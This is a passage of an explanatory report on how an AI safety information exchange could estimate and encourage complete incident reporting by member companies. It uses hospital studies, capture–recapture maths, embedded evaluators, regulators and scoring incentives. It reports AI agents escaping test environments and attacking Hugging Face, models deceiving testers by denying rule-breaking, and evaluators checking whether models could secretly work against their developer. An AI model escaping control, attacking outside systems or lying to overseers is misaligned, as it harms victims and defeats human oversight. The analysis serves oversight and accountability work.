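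*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, examined a national sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Hospital staff had reported about 14% of the harmful events that reviewers found.

| Study | Sample | Share of events that staff did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Sari and colleagues | 1,006 admissions to one English hospital | 83% |
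| Classen and colleagues | 795 patient records from three US hospitals | 99% |
| Inspector general | 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 | 86% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Sari and colleagues also counted incidents that harmed nobody. But in all three studies, staff left most events unreported, including serious ones.

Hospital administrators told the inspector general that staff had mostly not recognized the unreported events as something they should report, so much of this underreporting was probably not concealment. A nurse reporting to her own hospital also has no competitors to worry about. If coverage is this low without commercial rivalry, an exchange should expect large gaps even from companies that mean well.

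Patient records are not a complete list either, since staff reported 21 incidents that the English reviewers did not find in the notes. The Dutch study *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* points out that reviewing records is slow and expensive, and that reviewers often can't get more information from the people involved.

### AI incidents and company filings

No one appears to have compared an AI developer's internal records with what it tells an exchange. The closest study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026), used public sources. It matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, to 21 US-listed companies. It then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the 12 months after each incident.

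| Closest match in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language was often only loosely related to the incident. It covered both the type of technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the other 194. Chincholikar and Chawla also read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents that had seemed undisclosed, and found no missed disclosures.

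A second study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with more incidents. It combined three public databases and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after each one happened. For half of these incidents, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully independent.

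These figures don't estimate how much companies would withhold from a safety exchange, because they come from filings in which US securities law requires companies to disclose what is material to investors. The few incidents that appeared in filings had mostly cost a lot of money or led to legal action. They included losses of about $304 million at Zillow and about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. An agent that escapes from a test and harms nobody may cost its developer almost nothing, so the escape would rarely be material to investors, but other developers would badly need to hear about it.

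The incidents were also already public, so a company that left a widely reported failure out of its annual report wasn't keeping it secret. It may have explained the failure on its own website, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not search. They state that their findings don't imply that any company withheld information or broke the law. The database doesn't include failures that companies kept to themselves, which matter most to an exchange.

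The studies suggest that companies asked to report events that matter financially will leave out most of what goes wrong. An exchange would do better to define reportable events by what happened rather than by financial impact, as the SAFE draft does.

### Capture–recapture

A list from another source is usually incomplete, so an exchange may also want to estimate how many incidents appear in neither the list nor the member's reports. Biologists face the same problem when they can't count every fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch has marks, they infer that they marked about a fifth of all the fish.

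Suppose a member sent the exchange 12 reports, an independent check found 20 of its incidents, and four incidents appear in both. The member reported four of the 20 that the check found, or 20%. If those 20 are typical, the 12 reports also make up about 20% of all its incidents, so the total is about 60. In general, if a member reports n₁ incidents, a check finds n₂, and m appear in both, then

total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m, and coverage = m ÷ n₂.

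The two sources together contain 28 different incidents, so about 32 of the 60 appear in neither.

The same calculation can be applied to the English hospital, where the notes showed 303 incidents, staff reported 54, and 33 were in both. It gives a total of about 496 incidents, about 172 of them in neither source, and coverage of 11%. It doesn't work with the American counts, which add up to exactly the study's total of 393 events. That leaves no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero.

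For the estimate to be accurate, both sources must cover the same period. If the check covered only January to June and six of the member's 12 reports concern later incidents, the estimate for that half-year is 6 × 20 ÷ 4 = 30, not 60. Analysts must also match incidents correctly. If they miss one of the four matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

The least realistic assumption is that an incident's appearance in one source doesn't change how likely it is to appear in the other. Conspicuous incidents will often violate this assumption. A member can hardly avoid reporting an escape that took down a customer's website, and an outside investigator is also likely to find it.

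Suppose the member actually had 80 incidents, 20 conspicuous and 60 inconspicuous. It reported six of the conspicuous ones and the check found ten, with three in both. It also reported six of the inconspicuous ones and the check again found ten, but only one was in both. The exchange again sees 12 reports, 20 findings and an overlap of four, so it again estimates 60 incidents. That is 20 too few, and true coverage is 15%.

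Hidden free-riding can have the opposite effect if the member withholds its serious incidents and the check is good at finding them. Suppose the member had 28 serious incidents, of which it reported two and the check found 14, with one in both. It also had 20 minor ones, of which it reported ten and the check found six, with three in both. The totals are the same as before, with 12 reported, 20 found by the check and four in both, so the estimate is still 60, which is too high because the member had only 48 incidents.

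| What lies behind the same three figures | True total | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Every incident is equally likely to appear in each source | 60 | 20% |
| Conspicuous incidents are likelier to appear in both | 80 | 15% |
| The member withholds serious incidents, which the check finds easily | 48 | 25% |

Overall coverage looks best in the last case, even though the member reported only 7% of its serious incidents. An exchange should therefore estimate serious and minor incidents separately. Doing so would give the right total in all three cases, but would leave fewer incidents in each group to estimate from.

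Small numbers make the estimate very uncertain. With four matches out of 20, coverage could plausibly be from 6% to 44%, and the total from 28 to about 210. With 40 matches out of 200, the range for coverage narrows to 15% to 26%, but one developer is unlikely to have 200 incidents that an outsider could find in a year. An exchange could combine the checks on all its members to estimate their average coverage, but that wouldn't show which members were holding back.

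### Evaluators inside the companies

For AI developers, the most promising second source is outside researchers who work inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving such evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic gave six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms in detail.

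| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people for the whole company |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest training run of one kind | Covers only that run |
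| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests of its models' behavior | Six weeks |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Only the agreement with Anthropic clearly covers incidents in general. METR had asked OpenAI to let it analyze internal incidents too, which would have come closest to a check on coverage, but the first phase doesn't include this. Evaluators at OpenAI can't read employees' Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

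These limits also affect the estimate. If a company steers an evaluator toward incidents it has already reported, the two sources will overlap too much. For example, if the evaluator finds 20 incidents, including all 12 that the company reported, the formula gives a total of 20 and coverage of 60%, no matter how many others the company has hidden.

Even evaluators with wide access can't read everything. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six researchers will see only part of what Anthropic produces. Capture–recapture doesn't need a complete list, so this is less of a problem if they choose what to read at random than if they look only where the company suggests or where problems are easy to find.

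Outside researchers spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Companies also differ in what they let evaluators disclose. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. At Anthropic, METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

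Apollo's terms fall between the two. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. As the companies and the press have described them, none of these arrangements provides for sending findings to an exchange, although an exchange could read whatever the evaluators publish.

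Financial ties may also affect what evaluators find. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

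### Auditors and rival developers

Auditors may become another source of information about what members don't report. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company would have its own controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

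The accord is voluntary, and it is unclear whether any company has appointed an auditor specifically to meet it. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its agreements with the four organizations as supporting its commitments.

An auditor under the accord would assess whether controls work, not count incidents, and would report to the board committee. The accord as described gives the auditor no role in informing competitors. But checking whether a company detects and fixes problems will probably require its incident log. If the company agreed, the auditor could, with little extra work, compare a sample from the log with the company's reports to an exchange.

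OpenAI and Anthropic could also check each other. In September the two were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for safety problems, Mint reported, citing The Information. Similar tests in 2025 reportedly found that Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause harm.

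Under the proposed terms, each company would have the same kind of access to the other's models that paying customers have. This would expose few secrets but also reveal little about incidents. A tester could discover that a released model ignores certain instructions, and the exchange could then ask whether its developer had known, but the tester could not discover that an unreleased model had escaped from a test in May. Neither company would keep the other's data, and the final wording of the terms would determine whether a tester could share its conclusions with the exchange.

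### Victims, regulators and whistleblowers

Organizations that an AI agent breaks into can investigate their own systems without the developer's permission. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible. AI companies have often disclosed such break-ins weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

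Victims are usually free to tell an exchange what they saw, unless they have agreed with the developer to keep quiet. But they may not know whose agent was involved, so the exchange might be unable to match their reports to a member. They also see only the incidents that reach them, so an estimate based on their reports leaves out near misses inside a developer's own systems.

Regulators can demand information that nobody else can get. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 separately confirmed attacks.

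A regulator's incident count can set an upper limit on an exchange's coverage. If a developer has reported 80 incidents to a regulator but only eight to the exchange, coverage is at most 10%, and lower if there were other incidents. The exchange would first have to check that the regulator used the same definition of a reportable incident, and it might struggle to learn enough about each case to do so.

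California says it has learned little. In its complaint, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that OpenAI said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singles it out for something every major AI company has found.

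Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has kept from everyone else, including its evaluators. In October the California Department of Justice invited anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents to come forward (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of large AI developers who report serious dangers. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an industry exchange, so an employee who went directly to the exchange might lose that protection.

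Employees may also fear for their jobs. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, and that the dismissals could discourage others whether or not they were justified.

Whistleblowers choose what to reveal, usually the gravest cases, so an exchange can't use their reports to estimate how often members withhold findings. But one report can prove that a member withheld a finding. If each hidden incident had an independent 5% chance of reaching the exchange through an employee, a member that hid ten would have about a 40% chance of exposure.

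### Checking coverage without sharing secrets

Companies' main objection to outside access is that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, a worry that CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports among AI companies. The worry is reasonable, and it is stronger for an exchange, because the members themselves are rivals. In the OpenAI review, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

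However, an exchange can estimate coverage without learning which customers, model designs or methods of attack the incidents involved. It could give an evaluator inside the company the 12 reports the company had sent. The evaluator would draw 20 incidents at random from the company's internal log, check how many the reports describe, and tell the exchange only the result, such as four out of 20, with separate figures for serious and minor incidents.

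METR has already handled several rival companies' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished evidence for a joint report on the risks of AI agents, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which of their unpublished evidence it made public. A coverage check would need a different rule, because a company that could veto its own figure would probably do so only when the figure was low.

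Sampling from the log also avoids the problem of conspicuous incidents, since every entry is equally likely to be selected. It limits the check to incidents the company has noticed, which are the only ones it could be withholding. But a sample of 20 from a log of 60 entries has only a one-in-three chance of including the worst incident, so the evaluator should check every serious incident and sample only the minor ones.

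A company could still get around the check by keeping an incident out of the log. The evaluator could look for missing incidents by comparing the log with other records, such as alerts from monitoring tools or messages between employees. METR's researchers at Anthropic may be able to make this comparison, but OpenAI's evaluators can't search the company's Slack messages.

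## How members respond when contributions are scored

An exchange that scores members by rating their reports and estimating their coverage will miss some that withhold findings and mark down some that have shared everything. Whether scoring changes members' behavior depends on how often each error occurs and on the consequences of a low score.

### When sharing pays

Suppose that a member would lose 3 units by sharing a finding, counting staff time, legal risk and embarrassment together. It would lose 10 units from a bad mark, perhaps because the exchange would then cut its access to reports. The exchange gives a bad mark to 50% of the members that withhold a finding and 10% of those that share one.

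A member that withholds expects to lose 5. A member that shares pays 3 and still expects to lose 1, for a total of 4, so it does better to share. The 10% risk hangs over the member whatever it does, so only the extra risk from withholding affects its choice. In general, if the exchange marks down a withholder with probability α and a sharer with probability ε, a bad mark costs L, and sharing costs c, the member shares when

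(α − ε) × L > c.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 10, or 4, which is more than 3.

But a member can lower α by sending an over-sanitized report. If such reports cut the chance of a bad mark from 50% to 30%, the left side falls to 2 and the member withholds the details.

| What the member does | Cost of reporting | Expected loss from a bad mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the full finding | 3 | 1 | 4 |
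| Says nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Sends an over-sanitized report | Almost 0 | 3 | 3 |

Such a score gets silent members to contribute, but the exchange receives no more useful information than before. If the exchange tracked only the number of silent members, it would conclude that the score had worked.

The exchange could make over-sanitized reports easier to recognize, for example by checking whether a reader can answer the four causal questions. It could also make full reports less burdensome, since a member would share even at the 30% rate if the burden were below 2. Or it could raise the loss from a bad mark above 15, but that would also hurt members that have done nothing wrong.

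### Honest members with bad marks

An exchange with 20 honest members and a 10% error rate wrongly marks down two of them, on average, at each review. Over four reviews, an honest member has about a 34% chance of getting at least one bad mark.

The loss has to exceed c ÷ (α − ε) to make sharing worthwhile, and an honest member expects to bear a share ε of that loss. With a sharing cost of 3 and a 10% error rate, a less accurate score quickly becomes expensive for honest members:

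| Withholders that the exchange marks down | Loss needed to make sharing worthwhile | Honest member's expected loss at each review |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.75 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 15 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 60 | 6 |

In the last row, an honest member expects to lose twice as much from mistakes as it spends on reporting.

As scoring persuades more members to share, a bad mark becomes weaker evidence of withholding. If an exchange marks down 10% of members who share and 50% of those who withhold, then with 80 sharers and 20 withholders it marks down eight sharers and ten withholders. If the threat of a bad mark then persuades all 20 to share, the exchange still marks down ten members at each review, and all ten are honest. It can't forgive them, because members would then have no reason to fear a bad mark.

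A member with an honest reason for not sharing is even worse off. If a court order forbids a company to share, it may be scored as a withholder. It then expects to lose 5 at every review and can avoid this only by leaving. The exchange therefore needs to let members declare such reasons and appeal against marks. If appeals reversed half of the mistaken marks but only one in ten of the deserved ones, the chance of being marked would fall from 10% to 5% for members who share and from 50% to 45% for those who withhold. The gap would still be 40 points, so members would have the same reason to share, but honest members would lose half as much.

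Acting only on two bad marks in a row would protect honest members better, provided that scoring mistakes are independent. An honest member would have a 1% chance of two bad marks, and a member that always withheld would have a 25% chance. But a member that shared one finding and withheld the other would have only a 5% chance. With a loss of 10, the extra four percentage points would raise its expected loss by 0.4, so it would share the harmless finding and withhold the embarrassing one.

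### Firms that keep dealing with one another

A bad score can hurt a firm even without a fine, because other members can later share less with the firm they suspect. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) studies whether this prospect is enough to keep firms honest.

In the model, a group of firms meets repeatedly, and in each round every firm either discloses all its security information or conceals some. Within a single round, a firm always does better by concealing, but all the firms would be better off if everyone disclosed than if nobody did. The earlier 20-member example has the same structure.

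In one version, an outside monitor, such as a government agency or a research group, publishes its judgment of each firm after every round. The monitor catches most concealment but occasionally accuses a firm that disclosed everything. Naghizadeh and Liu use a 1994 theorem by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin to show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full disclosure. Every firm sees the same judgments, including any mistaken ones, and can respond in the same way.

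Two firms can limit the harm from a monitor's mistakes by shifting future gains between them. When the monitor accuses only one firm, that firm's future gains fall and the other's rise by the same amount. When it accuses both or neither, nothing changes. The transfer has to equal c ÷ (α − ε), the same threshold as before. If the cost (c) is 3, the chance of catching concealment (α) is 70% and the chance of a false accusation (ε) is 10%, the transfer is 5. Two honest firms are each as likely to gain as to lose from false accusations, so on average neither loses anything.

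In the other version, each firm watches the rest and forms its own opinion. Firm A may then suspect B while C does not, and if A stops sharing with B, C may think A is the one cheating. Naghizadeh and Liu show that a group of at least three firms can solve this by announcing their opinions after each round. A firm's announcement affects only how the group treats others, so the firm gains nothing by lying, but it also gains nothing by telling the truth unless the group adds an incentive. The result assumes that firms act alone, so it does not rule out two firms agreeing to vouch for each other.

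Naghizadeh and Liu leave the question of how patient the firms must be to later work, but the first example gives an idea. If the loss of 10 comes a year later, and the member values next year's losses at 70% of this year's, the loss counts as 7. The left side of the condition is then 2.8, and the member withholds. A 30% chance that the exchange will close before it can impose the loss has the same effect, which is a problem for a new exchange such as SAFE.

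Several of the paper's assumptions fit a safety exchange poorly. The firms are identical and always have something to disclose, so the monitor never has to judge whether a silent firm simply had nothing to report. The monitor's accuracy is fixed and requires no resources, whereas a real member can reduce it by submitting over-sanitized reports. Firms judge one another by what they can observe from outside, but a near miss in a rival's test system may leave no trace that outsiders can see. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and firms that expect nobody to share will still share nothing. The paper also has no data from a real exchange.

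### Fake contributions to a shared model

Researchers have tested free-riding and its remedies in federated learning, where several parties train one AI model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to every member. Each member trains it on its own data and returns the changes, called an update, and the server averages the updates into a new model. After many rounds, every member has a model trained on all the members' data. A member with no data can send a fake update each round and receive the same model.

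*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) tested several kinds of fake contribution on a server with 100 simulated members. The crudest was a set of random numbers. In one test, a common outlier-detection program ranked the free-rider sending them as the most normal member. A second program caught that fake but sometimes missed a cleverer one, in which the free-rider subtracts one of the last two shared models from the other. The difference is roughly the average of what everyone sent in the previous round, so the free-rider is resubmitting the others' work. A member of a safety exchange could do much the same by rewording last month's warnings.

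Lin and colleagues then built a detector that also measured how widely the numbers in each update varied. It caught a single free-rider, even one that added random noise as a disguise. But when 20 of the 100 members were free-riders, no cutoff separated them cleanly from the honest members, and the detector did worse as their share grew. All these tests used one small collection of handwritten digits. The server also kept no record of earlier rounds, though such a record might have improved detection.

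Members may not notice a problem with the finished model. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) trained models with five honest members and added one, five or 45 free-riders. The final accuracy was about the same each time, but training slowed, and with 45 free-riders it became extremely slow. They point out that most defenses look for abnormal updates, while a free-rider's copy of the shared model is designed to look normal. They recommend that servers routinely inspect how each member's data is distributed.

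Detection should be much easier in federated learning than in a safety exchange. The server can apply an update to the model and test the result on held-out data, which are examples with known answers that it has kept out of the training. A safety exchange can't test a report this way because it has no held-out set of future accidents. Every member in federated learning also owes an update whenever the server asks for one, so it can't pass off silence as having nothing to report. Lin and colleagues expect the held-out test to catch a member that trains on irrelevant data, but not one that copies the model's recent changes, because these barely affect accuracy from one round to the next.

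They also note that encrypting individual updates so the server can't see them would make free-riders harder to detect. The SCRAM project's encrypted calculations have the same drawback.

The accuracy results apply less well to safety information exchanges. Five honest members had enough data between them to train a good model, so going without the others' data made little difference. But in an exchange, one member may hold the only report of a particular danger.

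Rewards give free-riders another reason to cheat. According to the survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), a free-rider can enlarge its fake updates so that it seems to have contributed more and earns a bigger share.

### Better models for better contributors

An obvious remedy is to give better models to members that contribute more. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, worked out how to do this without payments. Suppose ten identical car companies would each collect 1,000 hours of driving data if they worked alone. If the server gives everyone the full shared model, they collect only 1,000 hours in total, because beyond that, another hour costs any company more than it gains. If the companies' costs differ, only the one with the lowest cost collects any data.

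Under the proposed rule, a company that contributes up to 1,000 hours gets only the model it could have trained by itself. Each further hour improves the accuracy of the model it receives by slightly more than is needed to justify contributing that hour, until the company qualifies for the full shared model. Using an example accuracy formula from Karimireddy and colleagues, each of the ten companies would contribute about 2,600 hours, or 26,000 in total. Every company would then receive the full model, so the server would never have to give any of them a less accurate one.

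This result assumes a server that knows what data costs and can count it exactly. If the score wrongly marked down one honest member in ten, the exchange would regularly have to carry out the threat. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that all data points are equally valuable and that nobody submits fake ones. Reports of safety incidents are not equally valuable, and a member could earn full access by reporting a hundred refused login attempts while withholding its one serious escape.

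The companies also end up no better off than if they had worked alone, because the rule uses the entire gain from cooperation to get more data from them. A voluntary exchange would have to leave its members some of that gain.

### Competitors that want one another to fail

A free-rider wants to save effort, but a competitor may also benefit when others do badly. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) analyzed a theoretical case in which each member wants a good model for itself and poor ones for its rivals. In that case, if members use one another's updates at all, each gains by distorting its own, and the collaboration becomes worthless.

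One proposed remedy is to charge each member the squared distance between its update and the average, and to divide each charge equally among the other members. Suppose three members estimate the same quantity and send 10, 11 and 12. The average is 11, so the charges are 1, 0 and 1. Once these are shared out, the first and third members have each paid a net 0.5 and the second has gained 1. If the third member sends 18 instead of 12, the average rises to 13 and that member pays a net 18.5.

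When everyone is honest, each member pays nothing on average, as in Naghizadeh and Liu's example with two firms. But this assumes that nobody knows in advance whose data will be unusual. If the third member's true figure is always 18 because it serves different customers, it pays 18.5 every time it reports honestly. In a safety exchange, the first developer to discover a new kind of failure would be in the same position.

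Dorner and colleagues simulated the charges while training models to recognize handwriting and to classify the mood of tweets. When the charge was high enough, members did best by adding almost no distortion. In the handwriting test, 90% of honest members paid less than 0.006 on average, while heavy distortion by a third of the members raised the model's error measure by 0.042.

They also designed a version without money, in which the server sends less accurate results to members whose updates look suspicious. A later revision of the paper corrects a mistake in the proof that the researchers found while using a language model to help check it formally. A member that ignores the shared results loses nothing when the server makes them less accurate, so it can distort its updates freely. A safety exchange would have the same weakness. Restricting access would put little pressure on a large developer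 that learns almost everything from its own tests, and such a developer may also hold the most valuable findings.

### Feedback, recognition and access

An exchange could use scores without punishing anyone, by telling each member its score in private, thanking the best contributors, or giving them fuller access. These uses do less harm when the score is wrong, but they also put less pressure on members. Suppose a member values recognition at 2 and has a 50% chance of losing it if it withholds a report, compared with 10% if it shares. Withholding then raises its expected loss by only 0.8. That may be enough to bring in reports of routine near misses, which members lose almost nothing by sharing, but not of an escape that could lead to a lawsuit.

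Private feedback carries no threat, so it can't persuade a member that withholds information on purpose. It can help a member whose lawyers remove settings from reports out of habit, because the engineers may not know that readers found their report useless.

The evidence on recognition is mixed. In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Jana Gallus (2017) gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. These editors were more likely to stay active than similar newcomers, and the effect lasted for a year. But the Swiss survey by Mermoud and colleagues linked sharing to hopes of better pay or job security, not to hopes of a better reputation, so a letter of thanks to a manager's employer might encourage more sharing than an award in front of other members.

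Publicly praising a firm in a safety exchange also reveals that it has had many incidents to report. Reittinger and colleagues propose a marketing label to show customers that a company shares threat information. A label for taking part reveals less about a firm's incidents than a ranking does, but if companies can earn it just by joining, it also rewards lurkers.

There is some indirect evidence that giving better contributors fuller access encourages sharing, since the Swiss managers who expected help in return shared more. Whether it persuades a member to share depends on how much the reports are worth. In the 20-member example, a member receives reports worth $38,000 a year, and sharing its own finding costs $10,000. If a bad mark means losing half of those reports for a year, withholding adds an expected loss of 0.4 × $19,000, or $7,600, so the member still withholds. If it means losing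 all of them, the expected loss rises to $15,200 and the member shares.

Cutting off all reports would also put the member's customers and the public at greater risk. An exchange could send urgent warnings to everyone and restrict only analysis, tools and meetings. But if members value the warnings most, restricting the rest would put little pressure on them. Companies that think the information lacks quality or value would hardly miss it. In Koepke's small survey, this was the most common reason for not joining an exchange or not joining an additional one.

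### Box-ticking, trust and departures

Scoring can lead members to work on the score and neglect what it is meant to measure. The over-sanitized report is an example, and the same result follows from the multitask argument about payment for volume. Mermoud and colleagues cite reviews suggesting that people may "game" laws that require them to share security information. Rewards for honest ratings may resist gaming better than the online experiment with peer prediction suggested. Dorner and colleagues cite another study, in which peer prediction produced forecasts about as accurate as those of people scored against the real outcomes.

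Penalties can also weaken members' sense of obligation to contribute. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported what happened when six of ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the small fine as the price of a service. Similarly, a member that once felt obliged to report might decide that it can withhold reports as long as it accepts a slightly lower score.

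Publishing scores could also discourage members from contributing. In *Awards Unbundled* (2014), Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Scott Lee tested awards among trainee health workers in Zambia. Employer recognition improved the trainees' performance, but comparing them with one another made it worse, especially among the weaker ones. A table of low scores would also show generous members how little others send. Karimireddy and colleagues cite research indicating that people contribute less when they merely believe others are free-riding.

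Some members may leave if their contributions are scored. The risk is small if a bad mark affects only access, because a member that quits loses all its access. The risk is greater if the exchange publishes the marks. Suppose a court order prevents a small company from sharing, and the company receives reports worth 3 to it but expects to lose 5 from bad publicity. It would do better to quit, although it has done nothing wrong and might have had something to share once the order lapsed.

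Koepke found that 95% of the firms asked had not left an exchange in the previous five years, but this doesn't show how they would react if their contributions were scored.

None of these studies followed an exchange before and after it began to score its members. The experiments on awards and fines involved individuals, whereas a company's lawyers and managers decide together what to report. An exchange could collect its own evidence by sending private feedback to a randomly chosen half of its members for a year and comparing the two groups' later reports. An exchange with 20 members could detect only a large effect. If members' average grades for detail typically differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.18 before the exchange could be reasonably confident that the feedback had worked.
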